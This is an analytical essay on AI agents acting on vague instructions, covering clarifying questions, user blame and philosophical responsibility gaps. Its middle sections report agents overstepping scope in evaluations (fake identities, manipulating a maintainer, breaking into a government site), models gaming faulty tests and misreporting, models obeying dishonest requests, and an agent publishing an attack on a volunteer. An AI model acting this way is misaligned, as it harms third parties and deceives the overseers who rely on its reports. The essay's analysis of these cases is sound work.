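Examples like these are useful only if they help with hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the old and new versions similar in practice and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. One example that Clubic describes arguably has this problem. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model is not allowed to invent a death in the family. But lying to the airline would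 be wrong whatever scope the user had agreed to, so the example gives little guidance on how to read "by any means".

Written guidance also describes how a developer hopes its models will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has said publicly that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document.

### Do models ask?

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took descriptions of real software problems, removed details that a programmer would need, and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents' main weakness was telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. When they did ask questions, they obtained useful information and solved considerably more problems than agents that couldn't ask.

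Finding the right question can also be difficult. In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact, and had them choose from a list which question to ask. Leading models did well on simple mathematics, but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. The models were told to choose a question, so the result doesn't show how often they would have asked one unprompted.

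In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete instruction either in one message or in pieces over several. Average performance was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. Models often made assumptions early, attempted a full answer and then relied on it too heavily when later messages supplied the missing details. An agent working in the folder could make the same mistake by deciding that the goal was to "free some space" before it had opened any files.

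These three studies used models that are now at least a year old. More recently, Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is encouraging because it suggests that users don't have to notice every problem themselves. But the comparison doesn't show whether the agent's questions were good, or how often it should have asked and didn't.

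Asking too often takes up the user's time, and OpenAI warned in its 2025 version that constant requests for trivial confirmations could also get users into the habit of approving everything. In the folder calculation, the penalty for each question would then stay at 1 while the value of the answer fell. Forty separate questions about forty files could therefore protect the researcher less than one question that listed all forty.

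In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues looked for a balance between confirming every step and confirming only at the end. Their model schedules confirmations by weighing the time people spend on them against the time they would lose redoing work after a mistake. In a study with 48 participants, this schedule reduced the time taken by about 14% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study measured time, so the schedule may not suit a task in which one mistake could destroy something irreplaceable.

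### When the answer would be no

Ambiguous wording played little part in some of the most serious failures of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, examined 122 runs of cybersecurity evaluations involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions affecting the real world in 10 of the runs. In the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting harmful code, without being asked to. The rate of about 8% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the tests involved hacking tasks and some had faults that made the intended goal difficult or impossible to reach.

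Those faults matter because agents that met an obstacle sometimes looked for a way round it outside their scope. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending similarly met blocks and broke into an Australian government website. The request for research may have been clear enough, but the agent needed to stop when it could continue only with access it didn't have.

The value-of-asking calculation explains why an agent might not stop there. It assumes that the values the agent assigns to outcomes measure what is good for the user. If an agent has instead learned to value finishing the task, and can predict that the user will refuse permission, asking only makes the task harder to finish. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were outside their scope, so better estimates of what OpenAI wanted wouldn't have stopped them.

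In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply when a test fails or access is refused, and to report that it can't complete the task if it sees no legitimate way to do so. This advice also works in an automated test, where there may be nobody to answer a question. The AISI results show that agents did not always behave this way.

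OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. The decision shows that a developer can catch such failures and act on them before release, though Jain's remarks don't show how often the model overstepped or what standard it had to meet.

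Her point about communication also applies to questions. When an agent asks for permission, the user's answer depends on the agent's description of what it has done and plans to do. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues that people overseeing an agent should rely on records it can't alter rather than on its own reports. Such records could supply the outside information that Li and colleagues call an anchor.

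Degioanni also wants limits that an agent can't reason its way around. In the folder example, the deployer could let the agent move files to the thirty-day bin but not delete anything permanently. The agent could then clear away hundreds of temporary files without asking. If it also moved the recordings there, the researcher would have a month to notice, provided the bin didn't empty without warning.

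## Does a vague instruction lessen the user's responsibility?

An agent's question can also take away a user's excuse. Suppose the manager of the rented flats tells her agent to reduce the arrears, and it asks whether it may frighten the tenants with a made-up court date, so she has to answer yes or no. If it never asks, she can later say she didn't want that, and some users may prefer to keep that excuse.

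### A dial from accuracy to profit

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. It used a common test of honesty, in which a participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

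In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. One of these three groups wrote a rule for each number on the die. Another trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

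Study 2 repeated this with 801 people but let those in the delegation groups report for themselves instead of delegating. About half did, and the figures below exclude them.

| Method of reporting | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Report a false number | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | Write a rule that produces false numbers | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
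| Training examples | Choose inflated examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Dial | Turn it away from "maximize accuracy" | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Because participants in Study 1 were randomly assigned a method, the gap between 75% and 15% implies that roughly 60 in every 100 would have been honest when writing rules but not when setting the dial. These people matter most for the question of blame because they apparently wouldn't spell out a lie but would ask for one in general terms.

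### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, or of having others see them that way, when they cheat. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid knowing that she has ordered a lie. Turning a dial towards profit instead gives her what psychologists call plausible deniability, because she can tell herself that she only expressed a preference and the machine worked out the rest.

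The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Honesty also fell, from 95% to 75%, among people who had to write explicit rules, which give no such cover. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it suggests that handing over the act makes cheating easier even when the instruction is clear. About half of participants delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the method was vague. People don't seem to have sought the cover, though they used it when they had it. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and similar feelings, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

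The dial's labels name profit as an aim, so a participant might think the researchers had given her permission to pursue it. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels, but those also mentioned profit. Six of the seven positions counted as cheating, so someone who set the dial at random would have been honest only 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But random setting can't fully explain the results. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the most dishonest setting, and chance would have put only a sixth of them there.

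The stakes were also tiny. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, and no other participant lost anything. People might be more careful with a tenant's home, or more tempted by a large sum.

### Asking in words

The manager types a sentence instead of setting a dial, as the 390 participants in Study 3 did. Each wrote one instruction for a chatbot and one for a person. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which was similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The study found no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

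Users can hint at what they want in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Perhaps fewer people cheated this way because they had to write the hint themselves, whereas the dial supplied it. Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, while the people who wrote them classed only 25% that way. Either some writers understated what they wanted or some readers were too suspicious, and we can't tell which from these figures.

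The larger difference was in what the agents did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for matching what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted maximum cheating, 42% of these people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time.

In Study 4's tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%, a small difference. When a participant wanted to declare nothing, the machine did so 61% of the time and human agents 26%. Both declared the full income in 35% of these cases. Human agents often compromised by declaring part of it, which the machine rarely did.

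A manager who hints at what she wants to a human assistant leaves the last step to somebody who may refuse or do something milder. If she gives the same hint to a machine that will probably do what she wants, she is closer to doing it herself, so the hint may excuse her less.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop four models from complying by adding one of three messages to the system's standing instructions or to the end of the user's request. The mildest was a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly became honest with any of the messages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly went on cheating unless the user's request ended with "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The equivalent ban worked best in the tax task too. A deployer who relied on such bans would have to write one for each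 task, and so foresee each way of cheating.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with current ones. The closest study is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), in which agents faced coding tasks they couldn't complete properly because a faulty test contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts and didn't clearly explain the conflict in about four out of five of those. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its attempts.

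These tests show that two people could type the same innocent instruction and get an honest report from one model and a report that disguises a failure from another. A user who knows her model's record can therefore foresee more than one who doesn't. No user in the tests asked for cheating, so they don't show whether the models would obey a dishonest request.

### Four managers, one instruction

Suppose the manager types "get the arrears down by the end of the month, whatever it takes", and the agent emails the tenants about a court hearing that doesn't exist. Her wording alone isn't enough to judge how much she is to blame.

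She may have hoped for this and left the threat out of her instruction so that nobody could find it there. If so, her vagueness does not excuse her, and it arguably makes things worse because she prepared her defence in advance.

She may instead have suspected it, because the agent had done the same at a colleague's office, and stopped it from copying her in on outgoing emails. She can truthfully say that she didn't know, but she avoided finding out because she would then have had to do something about it. If she would have said yes had the agent asked for permission, she is hardly better than the manager who hoped for the threat. If she would have said no, she was reckless with other people's peace of mind, though she didn't want them harmed.

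Suppose a careless manager has an agent email forty households without ever wondering what it will write. How much she is to blame depends on how easily she could have found out and on what was at stake. She bears a lot of blame here, because she could have read the first email in half a minute and forty households were going to receive one. The same inattention would hardly matter if the agent were sorting duplicate photographs.

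Finally, she may have had good reason to think this couldn't happen. Perhaps her supplier had guaranteed that the agent could send only the firm's standard reminder, and she had checked for months that it sent nothing else, but the supplier then changed the product without telling her. In that case she isn't to blame for the false hearing, though she still has to write to the tenants and correct it.

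A vague instruction therefore doesn't lessen responsibility by itself. It leaves the agent more courses of action, so the user has more to think about before she sends it. It also makes it harder for others to tell which of these managers they are dealing with. They would have to look at what she stood to gain, what she had seen the agent do before, and whether she had told it not to ask questions. The dial in Köbis and colleagues' experiments can't show whether a person wanted false reports or preferred not to think about them.

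Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. An agent could state its interpretation before acting on it, for instance "I will tell the tenants that there is a hearing on Friday". The careless manager would probably stop the agent, and the manager who preferred not to know would be aware of what it planned to do.

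In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that when a user supplies false context, responsibility shifts to that user. If the manager lies to the agent that the court has fixed a hearing for Friday, and the agent passes this on, she is responsible for the lie. A conscientious human assistant would have believed her too. The provision applies much less well to vague instructions, because a manager who says only "whatever it takes" hasn't given the agent anything false to rely on. Anthropic also has an interest in how responsibility is divided between its product and its customers.

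### How observers divide the blame

Experiments on blame show what people think, which may differ from what the user deserves. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people saw even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its human user, though they strongly regarded it as a tool. More active assistants received more credit than blame. The assistants helped with driving, and PsyPost (2023) reports that people divided responsibility this way only when the help came from AI.

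Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent chooses its own methods. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read a story in which an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Versions of the story differed in how much the user had specified. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average gap between the two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

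| What the user specified | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| Neither the goal nor the method, both of which the AI chose | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

A user who left out the method received 37 points less blame than one who ordered the hacking. Users who expect this have a reason to be vague, and Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that some would take advantage of it. But the stories also differed in what the user wanted. The user who only asked for money had an innocent aim, and no version included one who dropped a hint or took care not to find out. The experiment therefore can't show whether observers would also blame that kind of user less. Adding a story with the instruction "make money, and I don't need to know how" would help test this.

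The third row is odd because its user asked for nothing of the kind, yet she received as much blame as the user who set the goal. Perhaps participants blamed both for using such a system at all, or chose a number near the middle of the scale because they were unsure. The groups were small, with just over 50 people each, and the paper lists 162 people in the final sample even though it recruited 159.

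In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. The AI received about 26 points of blame, roughly half as much as a human user who set the same goal. The human hacker received about 94, compared with about 74 for an AI hacker. Participants evidently expected more of people than of machines in both roles.

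The user's blame also depended on how the story described the other parties. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although her actions were the same. Her ratings also fell when the story included a developer that had skipped its safety tests, even though this version added that she had left the AI unsupervised. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they did not have to blame one party less to blame another more. A user could reduce her blame by describing her agent as a set of components, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of the blame she deserves.

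People don't always judge someone more leniently for acting through a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Observers found a stingy offer less acceptable when a language model made it on a person's behalf than when a person made it. However, they were judging whether the offer was appropriate, not who was to blame for it.

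### The agent that attacked a volunteer

A real case in February 2026 raised most of these questions. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small change to make the code faster (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors (PC Gamer). The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally and accusing him of prejudice.

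The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh (2026) reproduced the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its proposals, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

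The agent got more direction from a file describing its personality than from the operator's messages. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The agent was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but "everything else" was "fair game". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

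Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% probability that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% probability that a person pretended to be an AI. His evidence for the first explanation includes about 59 hours of continuous activity and a writing style very different from the operator's. But he has no logs of the exchanges between the operator and the agent, so everything about the instructions rests on the word of an unidentified person.

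If the operator directed the attack, the anonymous statement is a lie and they are to blame for the attack. If they are telling the truth, carelessness seems a better explanation than plausible deniability, because they had no obvious use for an attack on a volunteer. The operator might not have foreseen this particular post, which Shambaugh describes as the first of its kind, but they could easily have foreseen that an agent with orders to push back, a public blog and nobody reading its drafts would sooner or later publish something hostile about someone. Having a person approve each post before it was published would have taken very little effort.

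If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, that doesn't lessen the operator's responsibility much, because the operator had left it free to rewrite its own instructions. But the standard version of OpenClaw, the software the agent ran on, already invited agents to do so, so the people behind that software share some responsibility. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

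The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who considers the apology half-hearted. The operator's conduct after the post appeared is harder to excuse than the original instructions, because by then they knew what the agent had done with its freedom and didn't need foresight to stop it. When the agent told them about the negative reaction, they replied, by their own account, "you should act more professional". They then left it running for six days after publication, and have not explained why. The attack stayed online even after the agent had published its own apology.

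## Is anyone morally responsible for a choice that no person made?

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have read its posts before they appeared and could have switched it off. Blame is harder to assign when everyone involved took reasonable care and an agent still chose a harmful way to reach its goal. Some philosophers think nobody is morally responsible in such cases. They call this a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems due but no one meets the conditions for it.

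### Control and knowledge

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts from two familiar conditions of responsibility, knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, these conditions divide responsibility between user and manufacturer. A man who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual gives the user control by telling her what to expect.

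No manual can list everything an agent might do to reach a goal. For example, the director of an outpatient clinic might tell an agent to shorten a waiting list of 600 people who need a first appointment. The agent can book appointments, write letters and close cases. It finds that check-ups for existing patients take up half of the clinic's time, so it discharges 200 patients who seem well and gives their appointments to people on the list. The list shrinks to 400. One of the discharged patients seemed well only because her heart medicine was working. Nobody checks her dose any more, and three months later she has a stroke.

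The director had some control, since she set the goal and could have stopped the agent on any day. But she expected it to fill cancelled appointments, and she never chose to discharge anyone. The supplier let the agent close cases so that it could tidy up the records of patients who had moved away. The developer of the language model had never heard of the clinic. Each controlled something that contributed to the stroke, but none knew that the agent would discharge patients to "cut the waiting list".

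Matthias wrote about machines that learn while they work. In one of his examples, a Mars rover remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and later drives into a hole. Its programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. A present-day agent can change similarly through its memory, even if its model stays fixed.

One reply is that makers and users know how often a system goes wrong. Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and doesn't help to settle responsibility. But a known error rate does seem relevant to responsibility. If the director knows that one in 100 of the agent's discharges is wrong, and she lets it discharge 200 patients, she should expect two wrong discharges. She can't know which patients they will be, but she knows enough to have to justify the risk. Matthias's argument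 is stronger when an agent chooses a method that nobody thought to test. The clinic could have spent months measuring how well the agent booked appointments without learning anything about how it would discharge patients.

### The argument in steps

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons, though bad ones. He then looks for somebody to hold responsible.

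The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. Even if they didn't, Sparrow thinks they aren't responsible for what a machine does when it learns and chooses for itself, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. The commanding officer took a risk, as she would with artillery that may miss. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices. And Sparrow can't see how anyone could punish the machine.

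Matthias makes the claims about control and knowledge in the table below. Sparrow adds the claim about the machine, as well as the moral premise in step 5. He asserts that premise only about killing in war.

| Step | Claim | Why critics deny it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have known what might happen | People sometimes have to answer for harm that they caused without fault |
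| 2 | When a system chooses its own means, the people who built, deployed and used it sometimes lack that control and knowledge | They chose to delegate, and the system was serving goals that people set |
| 3 | The system cannot be responsible either | A capable enough system could be |
| 4 | Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm | Follows from steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | It is wrong to use a system if nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes | Some gaps are tolerable or even welcome |
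| 6 | Therefore, it is wrong to use such systems | Follows from steps 4 and 5 |

Matthias does not draw Sparrow's conclusion. He thinks society can't do without learning machines and must find another way to deal with the gap. Applied outside war, step 5 would also rule out practices that few people think are wrong, such as prescribing drugs that occasionally kill a patient through nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war too, but he objects to weapons for which it would typically be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

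*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that arguments like Sparrow's presuppose something incoherent, a machine that chooses freely enough to excuse its commander and yet is not responsible itself. That combination does seem odd, but Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commander doesn't control but are too young to be responsible for them. The comparison shows that the combination is possible. It also counts against him, because hardly anyone would say that nobody is responsible when a commander arms ten-year-olds. Most people would blame the commander, mainly for arming them.

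Whether the clinic's director is in a similar position depends on how much she understood about what she was putting to work.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control would keep people responsible for what a system does. They build on the theory of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend this theory to people and machines working together, which gives them two tests for such control.

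Under the tracking test, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if they were different. One program seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures rather than the animals themselves. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

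The tracing test requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may fairly hold her to account for those effects.

We can apply the tracking test to the clinic by varying the patient and seeing whether the decision changes. The table compares the agent with a simple script that discharges anyone whose last two visits were recorded as "no change".

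| Patient | Right decision | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| His knee has healed, and both entries read "no change" | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge |
| Her medicine needs regular checks, as her notes state | Keep | Discharge | Keep |
| Her medicine needs regular checks, but only a scanned letter that the agent can't open mentions this | Keep | Discharge | Discharge |
| His knee has healed, but a receptionist entered his new address as a "change" | Discharge | Keep | Discharge |

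The script decides correctly for one patient, and the agent decides correctly for three. The agent responds to the doctors' actual reason for keeping a patient, and makes a mistake only when it lacks a fact. The woman who had the stroke is the patient with the scanned letter.

An agent can also fail the tracking test when it has all the facts. Fischer and Ravizza discuss an agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but can't bring himself to do it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly recognised the limits of their task and went past them. If the clinic's agent had read and understood the letter but still discharged the patient to bring the number down, she would have been no better off.

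Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count. The director wants shorter waits, the doctors want to monitor their patients, and the 600 people on the list have a claim to be considered too. A system can also be under meaningful human control while serving a bad purpose. If the director had wanted the number down regardless of the harm to patients, and the agent had acted accordingly, it would have tracked her reasons very well, and it would be easy to tell who was to blame.

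The script does much better on tracing. Anyone at the clinic can read its rule, and a nurse could have quickly pointed out that people write "no change" when a medicine is working, but nobody wrote down the agent's rule. The director knows that she is accountable for the patients, but believes that the agent only moves appointments around. The supplier's engineers know that it can close cases, but assume that the clinic decides whom to discharge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

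An agent that interprets its objective can therefore respond to people's reasons better than a literal system can, but fewer people may understand what it will do. The clinic could recover some of that understanding by having the agent state its method first. A doctor who read "I will discharge 200 patients" and agreed would know what she was answering for. The clinic could also remove the agent's permission to close cases, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. Staff could then be sure that the agent can't discharge anyone, even if they didn't know how it interprets "waiting list". However, patients with healed knees would keep taking up appointments until a doctor discharged them.

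The phrase "in a position to understand" can be read broadly. The director could have asked the supplier for a list of everything the agent was able to do, but she didn't. If being able to ask was enough to put her in a position to understand, there is no responsibility gap in the clinic case.

### Blame for the decision to delegate

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody always decides to use the system, and that person is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a military version to Roorda, who argues that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that a commander who uses one elsewhere is to blame for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that procedures are enough, because a general might not be able to make the judgements expected of her. She would have to judge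 whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

The reply also has a limit that better training wouldn't remove. Suppose a hundred directors make the same careful checks and give the same agent the same instruction, and one patient at one of the clinics has a stroke. All hundred directors took the same risk, so if the risk was reasonable, none of them is to blame for delegating. Blaming the decision to delegate therefore only narrows the responsibility gap to cases where delegating was reasonable.

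Someone could accept this and call the remaining cases accidents. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He needs a reason to treat the agent's mistakes differently, perhaps that a discharge looks more like a decision than a sandstorm does. The patient's family will ask why the clinic sent her away, and calling it an accident doesn't explain that.

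In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, but for a different reason. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. People already respond to wrongdoing in many ways short of full blame, such as correcting a child or supervising a careless colleague more closely, and they could respond to an AI agent in similar ways. However, the family may still want a response from a person.

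### Whose goal was it?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that a responsibility gap appears only if we ignore human goals. An AI system may set its own subgoals, but they serve goals that people gave it. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and, when in doubt, overestimates the risk of self-harm. That caution makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the program fails, the designers are responsible, and possibly also the institutions that approved it and the clinicians who thought it suitable for the patient.

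She also applies this to Matthias's rover. Driving into a hole defeats the purpose of exploring Mars, so the designers should account for it next time, and she expects they would accept responsibility for the loss.

Popa is right that the clinic's agent discharged patients to serve the director's goal of a shorter list, not purposes of its own. But setting a goal doesn't make a person blameworthy for every means used to reach it. Popa agrees with Matthias that people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't fully control, so an investigator can use her account to decide where to look but may still find no one at fault. Her account also fits some recent cases awkwardly. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a passing score, but OpenAI had not told them to get one by any means available. Popa could reply that the agents acquired that aim through training, which people carried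 out.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real problem is an abundance of responsible people. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would be appalled if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't prevent it.

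Kiener concludes that a person has to answer for a harm, even if she wasn't at fault, if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to achieve what a duty was for, the duty becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For the driver, that includes facing the parents. Kiener admits that his argument offers the best explanation of such cases, rather than a proof.

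The clinic's director and the supplier's engineers all contributed to the stroke and had a duty to protect patients. Under Kiener's condition, each of them owes the patient an answer, even though the others owe one too.

This doesn't quite contradict Matthias. He mainly asks whether it is just to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control, while Kiener expressly separates having to answer from being to blame. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the stroke, but a dozen people still owe the patient an explanation. Kiener's view is attractive because victims often want an explanation first. But if a dozen people each say that they did their best, the patient may know little more than before, especially if none of them can explain why the agent interpreted its goal as it did.

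### Gaps worth having

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from people who accept them but see little cause for concern. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that some gaps are welcome. People often face choices in which every option wrongs somebody. They can pretend otherwise, hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Danaher thinks that handing the choice to a machine is easier on people, because nobody then has to carry the burden.

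The clinic might have one free appointment and two patients with equally urgent needs. If an agent picks one, no doctor has to bear the distress of turning the other away. Susienka, who argued that somebody should bear the moral weight of a grave decision, would probably object that the patient who loses out deserves to have a person face what the choice means for her. A doctor who must make such choices every day may also be quicker to demand a second appointment slot. Danaher's argument doesn't cover the woman with the heart medicine, because discharging her was a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

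### Could the agent be responsible?

An AI system can already be responsible in one sense, because it can have tasks, as Porter and colleagues allow. The clinic can give the agent the job of managing the list, and people can then say that it did the job badly. Giving it a role helps investigators find where things went wrong, but doesn't identify a person who owes the patient reasons for the decision. A letter that says "our scheduling assistant is responsible for discharges" would describe the task accurately but would otherwise be misleading.

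The best case for holding an AI system fully morally responsible rests on a comparison with people. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, hold that people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes, provided that they respond to reasons in the right way. A person is responsible for her choices even though her genes and upbringing shape them. If compatibilists are right, being trained by engineers doesn't by itself excuse a system, and there would be a serious case for holding a system responsible if it responded to reasons as well as a person does.

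Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, say that a moral agent must control its actions, foresee their outcomes and evaluate both against some standard. They see no barrier in principle to a machine meeting the first two requirements and think that evaluation is the hardest. A full moral agent must also be able to choose its own standard, as well as apply someone else's. The clinic's agent could arguably foresee that a patient without check-ups might fall ill, and weigh that against the people still waiting, but the clinic chose the aim. Sileno and Zurek, who believe that people are ultimately responsible, suggest leaving the choice of standard to the designer, which also makes clear whose policy the machine is applying. Most clinics would switch off an agent that rejected the waiting-list target as unjust, even though it would come closer to moral agency.

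Fischer and Ravizza would add that the agent has to take responsibility, which means seeing that its choices affect other people and that those people may fairly resent it for them. An agent can write that it sees this. The agent that attacked Shambaugh published an apology while its attack stayed online. People also apologise without meaning it, so it would be better evidence if the agent remembered the harm, repaired what it could, and took more care in situations nobody had trained it for. This is difficult for an agent whose deployer can wipe its memory.

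Sparrow's standard is stricter. He thinks that only something we could punish can be responsible, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to move us, so that if we punished the machine by mistake, we would feel that we had wronged it and owed it compensation. An army that built such machines would have to mourn them like its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building them. The weak point in this argument is the link between responsibility and suffering, since a person incapable of distress might still know that he had done wrong and be able to say why he did it. Kiener defines a responsible agent as one that others can sensibly ask for its reasons, a definition that doesn't mention suffering.

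Even if the machine were a responsible agent, the director would still share responsibility for what it did. A manager who sets an impossible sales target shares the blame with the salesman who cheats to meet it. Sparrow assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what a machine does autonomously, but the same assumption about people is plainly false.

### The person nearest the accident

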